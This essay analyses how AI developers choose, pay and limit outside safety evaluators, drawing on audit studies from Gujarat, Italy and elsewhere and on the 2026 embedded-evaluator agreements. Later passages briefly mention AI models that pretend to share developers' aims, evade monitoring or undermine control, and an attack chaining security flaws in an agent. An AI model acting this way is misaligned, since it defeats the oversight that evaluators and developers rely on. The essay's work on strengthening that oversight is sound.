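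The regulator had already been concentrating its inspections on the plants it thought were dirtiest. Half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it suspected most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. In the 2014 working paper, they also estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

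The 100-developer example can show the same pattern. Suppose a regulator has 50 places with the strict evaluator and knows enough to send it 16 of the 20 unsafe models. The evaluator catches 14.4 of them, compared with 9 if the regulator picked models at random. Auditing the other 50 models equally strictly would add only 3.6, because four unsafe models are left.

The small rise in compliance is an experimental result, while the threefold difference comes from a statistical model fitted to the data. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Their results therefore support giving inspectors discretion together with better information, but not leaving AI evaluators to guess which developers are dangerous, particularly since AI regulators have far fewer past inspections to learn from.

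Targeting can also move harm from one place to another. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that knows which harms an auditor sees most clearly and directs its safety work at those harms. In the paper's numerical example, three harms start at the same size, but society cares three times as much about the first.

When the auditor divides its attention equally among three harms, the developer reduces each by about 16%. When the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that one by 31% and the others by only 5%. The total remaining harm, weighted by how much society cares about each one, then falls from 4.19 to 3.97. If society cared about all three equally, the total would rise from 2.51 to 2.59. Concentrating on the worst danger therefore helps, but concentrating on whatever the auditor can measure best may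 increase total harm. Burnat and Davidson likewise find that the developer's response can make outcomes better or worse.

### Tests that developers can't predict

A developer may know about dangers that the evaluator has never heard of. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, argues that to get the developer to work on those dangers anyway, the evaluator should reveal less about its test.

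Suppose ten skills matter to society, and the evaluator can test only four. If it publishes the four, the developer trains its model on those and neglects the rest. If it keeps its list secret and tests one skill at random, a developer that thinks any of the ten might come up will train for all of them. The developer then works on six skills that the evaluator couldn't have tested, which no published, fixed list can achieve.

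The outcome depends mostly on the developer's beliefs about which tests the evaluator will run. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the probabilities the developer assigns to the possible tests and the true importance of those tests. B is the largest gap between any two models' scores on the same test, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25. A developer that correctly guessed the evaluator's four skills would train only for those.

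Each round of testing reveals more of the list. Asking more questions per round makes the score steadier but reveals the list faster. With 400 possible tasks and 8 questions per round, the upper limit on society's loss reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. With one question per round, reaching that point would take 400 rounds, but each score would be very noisy.

The evaluator can counter this by adding areas its tests missed, for instance after users report failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this with the results of 48 AI systems on a general-knowledge test. The evaluator initially knew four of eight skills. If it never corrected its list, the developer's training kept drifting further from what society needed, but if it corrected the list every round, the drift peaked and then shrank. The worst combination was to publish many tasks and rarely update them, which Truong and colleagues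 note is how many public tests work.

Outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is strict, so a lenient evaluator could also use the argument for secrecy to hide poor work. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing old questions after replacing them, or by showing the current ones to a trusted reviewer. The model also assumes that the developer has to take the test. If developers could refuse, an unpredictable test might drive away those who feared the results.

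### Risks that neither side understands

A developer can't hide what it doesn't know. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer and a regulator who are both unsure how harmful a new AI system will be. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is. Either can learn more from a beta test, which releases the system to a limited number of users first.

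Taxes don't solve the problem in their model. An optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual harm, so it releases too widely. A tax on expected harm could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. The developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

In the model, the regulator's best policy is to limit the number of users in the beta test, then approve or withdraw the system after seeing the results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer wants at least as many users as the limit allows.

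The size of the test depends on a ratio Λ, the expected future benefit of the information divided by the expected net harm of the test. For a population N, the ideal number of test users is κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ. κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, and α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of such a result grows with the number of users. If α is 0.5 and κ is a tenth of the population, a regulator that puts Λ at 0.1 would test the system on 2.5% of the population, and a developer that puts it at 0.15 would test it on 5.6%.

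Better information helps in this model because the regulator can require the test and both sides see the results. Guerreiro and colleagues say the beta test doesn't sort developers by what they privately know. They think liability for actual harm works fairly well when developers know much more than regulators but the two broadly agree about the risks. Their case for compulsory testing is therefore strongest for new dangers, and it doesn't cover how to deal with a developer that has already found a fault and kept quiet.

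The policy also requires that the regulator be able to reverse a release. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the regulator can't recall it. For such models, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator either allow or forbid the release, without a trial.

### Conditions under which better information helps

Publishing failures can help or harm screening, depending on how people treat developers that avoid evaluation. In the example of the 100 developers, suppose that publishing a failure raises the developer's loss from 2 to 5, and that the penalty for unaudited release is 4 where buyers or regulators impose one. As before, a developer that fails in secret faces the same penalty, because outsiders can't tell that anyone examined its model.

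The last two columns show what happens when the evaluator's false-pass rate falls from 30% to 10%. The zeros follow from assuming that developers know when their models are unsafe, so real changes would be less abrupt. In the third row, a penalty above 8 would turn the loss into a gain.

| Evaluation | Release without evaluation | Failures | Unsafe models caught, of 20 | Expected effect of better information |
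|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No penalty | Secret | 14 → 0 | Worse screening, more reliable certificates |
| Voluntary | No penalty | Published | 0 → 0 | None, because unsafe models stay away from both evaluators |
| Voluntary | Penalty of 4 | Secret | 14 → 0 | Worse screening, more reliable certificates |
| Voluntary | Penalty of 4 | Published | 14 → 18 | Better screening |
| Compulsory | Barred | Secret | 14 → 18 | Better screening, if developers can't choose a weaker evaluator |
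| Compulsory | Barred | Published, with the developer's own test results | 14 → 18 | Better screening on the same condition, but developers may run fewer tests of their own |

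## Whether findings change when someone else picks and pays the inspector

Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI evaluator reports more faults when a third party hires it. Researchers have tested the same question with pollution auditors in India and municipal auditors in Italy, and others have studied what companies gain by choosing their own accountants.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

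In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

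*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that this worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

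With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. In 2009 and 2010, one group kept the old system while the other got a new one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at whatever price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
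| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of them without warning |
| What accuracy earns | Nothing | Nothing extra in the first year; in the second, the most accurate half of auditors get 52,500 rupees and the rest 35,000 or 40,000 |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups. Auditors working under the old system had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with a fifth of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have invented results that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

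Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80%. If auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, these figures imply that under the old system they passed about 65% of the readings that should have failed, and under the new one about 14%. This gap is similar to the one between the lenient and strict evaluators in the 100-developer example, who pass 60% and 10% of unsafe models.

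But in Gujarat, the lenient and strict auditors were often the same firms. Some worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the new system. The same AI evaluator may therefore be strict or lenient depending on who hires it and whether anyone checks its work.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

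The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour only where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty. An honest AI evaluation might likewise do little to change the behaviour of a developer that could release its model regardless of the findings.

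The first three changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Checks would do less good if plants still hired their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. A randomly assigned auditor on the old fee would have been tempted to skip measurements.

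Pay for accuracy began in the second year, which gives some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution in the new system's audits jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, while reports from the other plants hardly changed. This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing, and something else could have changed at the new year. The trial therefore supports the whole package, but doesn't prove that random assignment works alone.

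Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted predetermined fees. National rules issued in 2025 use random selection too, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. That December, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs a central fund, so that companies stop paying their auditors directly.

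### Mayors and their auditors in Italy

An Italian reform comes closer to showing what happens when only the way auditors are chosen changes. Until 2012, mayors in effect picked the auditors who oversaw their municipality's budget. Since then, local offices of the interior ministry have drawn auditors at random from a list. The rules on auditors' pay, which left mayors little discretion, stayed the same.

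Each municipality moved to the new system when its auditor's three-year term ended, and the timing varied for reasons unrelated to the reform. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) therefore compares municipalities that had already switched with those still waiting, using data on 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015. After the switch, budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. Most of the extra money came from property tax, apparently because municipalities began to collect it from owners who had been avoiding it.

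These results measure how municipalities managed their money, not whether auditors' reports became more accurate. Italian municipal auditors also advise on budgets in advance, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. Still, the reform covered most of the country, while the Gujarat trial covered a few hundred plants.

The reform also changed how often auditors were reappointed and who was on the list. Before it, 57% of auditors got a second term, but almost none did afterwards. Nearly 14,000 newcomers joined the list and made up about 60% of it. In small municipalities, most of the improvement came where the draw selected a newcomer. But larger municipalities also improved, even though they had to take auditors with previous municipal experience, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

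The effect was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. Vannutelli considers this suggestive evidence that auditors had been lenient because they hoped to be reappointed. That is a reason to make AI evaluators' appointments non-renewable.

In the abstract of a revised version, Vannutelli reports that the benefits were greatest where mayors had been most likely to control their auditors, but also grew with auditors' expertise. An auditor drawn at random may be less biased but less well informed. This trade-off would matter more for AI, because an evaluator new to a developer's systems has far more to learn than an accountant new to a town.

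Random draws also have practical problems. About one in five of the auditors drawn first turned the job down, and most of those who did lived far away. In 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees. Both parties to an audit may prefer the old arrangement, and they have good reason to keep lobbying for it after a reform passes.

### Companies that choose their accountants

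In most countries, companies choose the firms that audit their accounts. Early American studies of companies that changed auditors compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new opinions were generally no more favorable, so researchers concluded that shopping for opinions didn't work.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, tested whether British companies get more favourable audit opinions by choosing when to keep or replace their auditors. He used a statistical model, based on companies that changed auditors and companies that didn't, to estimate each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it hired a new one. Companies tended to make the choice with the lower estimated chance, as they would if they were shopping successfully for opinions.

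An example with invented numbers shows why the older comparison can mislead:

| | Companies | Unfavourable opinions | Unfavourable opinions if they had done the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed auditors | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Kept their auditor | 900 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 260 |

Most companies that changed auditors still got an unfavourable opinion, but this doesn't show that changing was pointless, because 80 of them would have got one if they had stayed. Companies that kept their auditor avoided 90 unfavourable opinions, compared with 20 for those that changed. An AI developer that has used the same evaluator for years could therefore be benefiting from leniency that a public record of changes would not reveal.

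The method has two weaknesses. Nobody can observe the opinion a company would have received from a different auditor, so the result depends on how accurately the model estimates it. A more favourable opinion may also be the right one, since some companies dismiss auditors for being too cautious.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies that changed auditors between 1996 and 1998, and estimated that shopping motivated 17% of dismissals. These companies had to announce the change promptly and disclose any disagreements from the previous two years, which may have discouraged some shopping but didn't end it.

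Dismissals that Lennox attributed to opinion shopping, based on his model, came later in the reporting period than others. He suggests that companies may wait until they can predict the auditor's opinion, spend longer looking for a compliant replacement, or want to give the new auditor less time to find problems. An AI developer that replaced its evaluator shortly before a release could have done so for any of these reasons. Lennox also found that independent members of a company's audit committee were more likely to leave if the committee had disapproved of such a dismissal. An AI developer's internal safety board might be a weak safeguard because its members could also leave after the board opposed a change of evaluator.

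Mandatory rotation would stop a company from keeping a lenient auditor indefinitely, but the company could still choose a lenient successor. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and auditors still falsified readings.

Studies of rotation in financial audit disagree, partly because some countries rotate the firm and others only the partner in charge. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later, as one would expect if new auditors need time to learn. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found more encouraging results in China, where only the partners had to rotate. Auditors there made more corrections to company accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partners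 may have been more careful because they knew a successor would soon see their work.

*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) used Lennox's method in Spain and found that companies got more favorable opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing audit partners. An earlier Chinese study found that changing partners worked too. Results from one country may therefore not hold in another, let alone for AI.

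### Approved certifiers and the PIP breast implants

European makers of medical devices can choose their certifier from the "notified bodies" that national governments have approved. Hadfield and Clark cite private certification of medical devices as a hopeful precedent for AI, but Europe's system also produced a notorious failure.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. The certifier didn't test the implants or examine the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010,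 after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

The PIP case is better evidence that inspection rules were weak than that companies shouldn't choose their own certifiers, though it is often used to argue the latter. TÜV Rheinland was a large, established certifier, and there is no good evidence that PIP picked it for being lenient. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, though they did have to act on signs of a problem. A randomly assigned certifier that did only what the rules required would probably have missed the fraud too.

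The EU has since tightened the rules but still lets manufacturers choose their certifiers. Certifiers must make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of the product. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any application that it withdrew before a decision or that another certifier refused. The last two rules address manufacturers trying one certifier after another, and they would be easy to copy for AI.

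### The proposal to assign credit raters

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to the securities they rate. In May 2010, the Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken that would have had a board choose which agency gave each complex security its first rating. Issuers could still have bought further ratings, but they could not have avoided an agency by refusing to hire it.

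The final law weakened the Senate's system. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the question first, then implement the system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors (U.S. Code, 2010). SEC staff wrote the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and the Commission itself took no position on the findings.

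According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's report considered assignment, changes to an existing rule on sharing information, and new ways of paying the agencies, and recommended a roundtable as the next step. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes this as a call for more research before a decision. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never introduced assignment.

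Opponents argued that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to be accurate, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as endorsed by the government. Both worries are reasonable, but the United States never tried the system, so its rejection is little evidence of whether assignment would have worked. The proposal stalled largely because Congress let the SEC look for a better alternative without setting a firm date for a decision. A law on AI evaluators could avoid this by having assignment take effect automatically on a fixed date unless the regulator had adopted an alternative.

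The market's structure would have been a problem in any case. The Congressional Research Service (2024) counts ten registered agencies, three of which earn 91% of the revenue. If all ten rated complex securities and had an equal chance of selection, 70% of the work would go to the seven that now earn 9% of the revenue. Weighting selection by size would avoid overloading the small agencies but mostly preserve existing market shares.

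The existing rule that the SEC staff considered changing is more modest. It requires issuers to make the information they give a hired agency available to other agencies, so that those agencies can publish their own ratings. Agencies made little use of it because nobody was paying them to. An AI developer could similarly be required to give a second evaluator the same access as the one it hired, but someone would have to pay for it.

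### Which remedies would work for AI

Auditing pollution is much easier than evaluating the most advanced AI models. Two technicians who sample the same chimney can expect similar readings, whereas experts disagree about how to measure some of the most serious risks from AI. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while only a few companies build leading AI models and few organisations can examine them well.

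Small numbers would weaken back-checks most. If five developers each released four models a year, rechecking a fifth of the evaluations would mean four rechecks a year, or one for each of four evaluators. Even if one evaluator was as bad as the lenient evaluator in the 100-developer example, and a strict evaluator did the rechecking, it would take about six years to have an even chance of catching the lenient one passing an unsafe model. Rechecking every evaluation would cut this to a little over a year but would take more of the scarce experts' time.

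Rechecking individual measurements, as the engineering colleges did, would be more practical. A second team could repeat a few hundred of an evaluator's attempts to break a model's safeguards and compare the success rates. One recheck could reveal a careless or dishonest evaluator, even if the model was safe. This would not work for questions such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, because the second team would have no reliable measurement to compare. For those questions, evaluators could be tested on models with planted faults.

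Paying for accuracy is riskier. An evaluator that earned a bonus for matching repeatable measurements would have a reason to focus on those and neglect dangers that are harder to measure. This was less of a concern in Gujarat, where the regulator had already decided which pollutants mattered. Until there is similar agreement about which AI dangers matter, a flat fee that covers a thorough examination would be safer.

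Random assignment is much less of a surprise when there are only four evaluators, because every developer would know all of them and could cultivate good relations with each. Even with so few evaluators, though, a developer couldn't dismiss one for a bad report. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. For AI, a nonrenewable appointment of two or three years would probably work better than a new random assignment for every release. Whoever makes the appointments would also have to control the evaluator's next job, or the evaluator might soften its reports to please other developers that could hire it.

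The case for a central fund is somewhat weaker than the case for taking away the developer's choice of evaluator. Italian municipalities improved without changing the rules on auditors' pay, while Gujarat changed both who paid auditors and how they were chosen. If a fund is politically impossible, requiring the developer to pay an assigned evaluator a fixed fee might achieve much of the same result.

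Surprise checks of the released product would transfer well to AI. PIP had one gel for its certifier and another for its customers, and an AI developer could submit one version of a model and release another. An evaluator could detect this by testing the public service without warning, or by comparing digital fingerprints of the model it examined and the model in use. A fingerprint would not cover changes to the filters and instructions around the model, so the evaluator would need to do both.

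Frequent rotation seems to be the worst trade-off, because each replacement has to start again and, with so few alternatives, might be less capable. Rotating only the person who leads the evaluation would be less disruptive, and the Chinese evidence suggests people work more carefully when they know a successor will soon look at the same files.

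## How AI developers have chosen their evaluators so far

When leading AI developers have let outsiders examine their models closely, they have mostly picked evaluators with good reputations and then limited what those evaluators could study, see or publish. The record covers only a handful of companies, and most of the agreements that put evaluators inside a developer's offices date from the second half of 2026.

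### Whether anyone examines the model

A 2024 survey of public information found only one recent case of a leading developer letting a specialised evaluator test a model before release. Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute minimal access to a model. Google had also paid outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro over several weeks, and summarised their results itself. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in AI safety assumed otherwise.

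A year later, OpenAI was routinely using outside testers before its major releases. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes, and said it had given assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, hacking, laboratory biology and long unsupervised tasks. METR also had the company answer a checklist about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though this confidence depended on OpenAI answering honestly.

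Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This partly addresses the problem of developers updating a system without a new assessment.

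METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic around the same time. Two exercises at OpenAI followed in the summer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one of them, a six-day investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The other was a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

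On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly pledged the same day that his company would do likewise. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November.

Much less is public about how the other large American developers choose evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which includes independent assessments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, backed Amodei's proposal. Google and Meta took part in METR's exercise but xAI did not, though it may have used other evaluators.

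The theory of unravelling predicts that once the best developers open up, the rest come under suspicion and follow. Something like this may have happened between Anthropic and OpenAI, since OpenAI made its pledge within hours and signed agreements about two months later. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face breach, and it offered less access than Anthropic had. If buyers and governments were treating silence as a bad sign, Google, Meta and xAI would have had strong reasons to publish detailed terms that autumn. Signing a general promise may have been enough to avoid suspicion.

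### Whom developers invite

OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Faculty, the AI business of Accenture, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face. In 2024, SecureBio was still asking developers to let it test models before release.

None of these four is an obvious choice for a developer that wants an easy pass. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls them all good choices, though it is otherwise critical of the programme. METR's record suggests it is willing to report problems. According to CNA, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during the summer pilot. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR three months later, which is mild evidence against the prediction that developers drop evaluators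 who find faults. Redwood took part in both summer exercises but isn't among the four, though it may have had other plans.

An evaluator's good reputation is weaker evidence of strictness than it seems, because nobody has measured how often these evaluators wrongly give a pass. The field is also so small that developers have few credible evaluators to choose from.

Both companies chose METR, which is close to pooling (different types of developer making the same choice), so any difference their choices reveal would be in the terms they offered.

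Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarises the criteria Anthropic published for its evaluators. The evaluators need deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must not own any part of Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish.

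METR easily meets the financial test because it is funded by donations and public grants. Accenture is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it would survive losing that work. A test that excludes only financially dependent evaluators would therefore let it through, even though the people who manage the partnership would have good reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic.

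OpenAI has a similar complication with Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Turning down that much money suggests independence, but OpenAI is paying Goodfire for its work, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but its work shouldn't count as an outside check on them.

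OpenAI's influence over the choice continues after it has picked an organisation, because it must review and approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, since the staff will handle valuable secrets, but they are broad enough that OpenAI could use one to reject an awkward candidate without explaining why. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among its protocols, so OpenAI has at least adopted the kind of rule that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

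### Which questions evaluators may pursue

On 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published a list of subjects it wanted outsiders to examine. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the list had four areas and seven principles. A developer that publishes such a list may help evaluators prepare, but it also sets the agenda before they start work.

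The November agreements divide the work among the four organisations:

| Evaluator | Subject | Payment from OpenAI | Where the findings go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to control them, and whether anyone would notice | Yes | Two public reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Yes | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
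| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; possibly also its monitoring | No, though it may accept computing credits | Public, after redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training | No, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A public report, after redaction and with nothing on internal-only models |

Apollo has four claims to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are precise and important. They are also the claims OpenAI would like to make, so Apollo's task is closer to checking a safety argument than to looking for whatever might be wrong.

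METR has more freedom, because it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. It is supposed to look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Much unwanted behaviour may arise during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, so the largest such run is a sensible place to look. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, as Mother Jones noticed, that the assessment would be narrower than the method METR had proposed for estimating the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. The scope of the second assessment, on monitoring, was still under discussion when OpenAI announced it.

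Transluce will study whether OpenAI's tests are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses those tests to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The second study is at least as important as the first, because even an excellent test does little good if the company releases the model whatever the result.

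Anthropic has given SecureBio one of the narrowest tasks, to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio did a pilot review of the previous report.

A narrow scope can undo the benefit of a strict evaluator. Suppose half of the 20 unsafe models in the 100-developer example have faults entirely outside the agreed questions. The strict evaluator still catches 90% of the faults it is allowed to look for, so it catches 9 of the unsafe models and passes the other 11, or 55%. The lenient evaluator, with no limit on its questions, passes 60%. If half of the developers with unsafe models also know where the fault is and steer the questions away from it, the strict evaluator catches only 4 or 5.

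OpenAI's four assessments are each narrow, but they overlap less than they might have, and together they give some attention to training, internal use, monitoring and the company's own tests. A sceptic would worry more about the gaps, because OpenAI negotiated each scope separately and was the only party to all four negotiations. An evaluator who could see every agreement would be well placed to ask which subjects none of them covered.

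### How much evaluators can see

Evaluators now get far more time than they used to. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had a combined 18 working days on site. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total if they are there full time. Transluce's first exercise lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with deeper access.

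The extra time matters because a first impression can be wrong. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and initially thought attackers couldn't use them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team kept working and combined the flaws with another method to create an attack that succeeded about half the time. A team with only a few days might well have reported the flaws as harmless.

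Altman had promised "employee-like access." The evaluators acknowledge that the November agreements give them less than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts from training and testing, and documents explaining why OpenAI considers its models safe. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

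Apollo can examine code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, though Apollo would find it hard to verify this for material it never sees.

Anthropic gave METR considerably more access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic adds that Anthropic worries that the design could leak because METR's people may also work with other companies, but that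 it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong reason. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six see.

That separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but if METR's team at Anthropic discovered a new way for a model to evade monitoring, the contract might also stop that team from telling METR's team at OpenAI what to look for.

The two companies also differ in how freely evaluators can talk to their staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which employees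 discuss problems. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

When a company uses an approval list, an employee who thinks a safeguard is weak may have to say so to an outsider while the company listens. Few employees will do this unless they are prepared to lose their jobs.

A dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety in October made this concern more pressing. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

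OpenAI describes the programme differently, saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for current safety claims. These statements address the charge about the pledge but don't explain the dismissals, so the case is poor evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI removed someone who knew both the evaluators and the systems they had studied, just before a new group of evaluators arrived.

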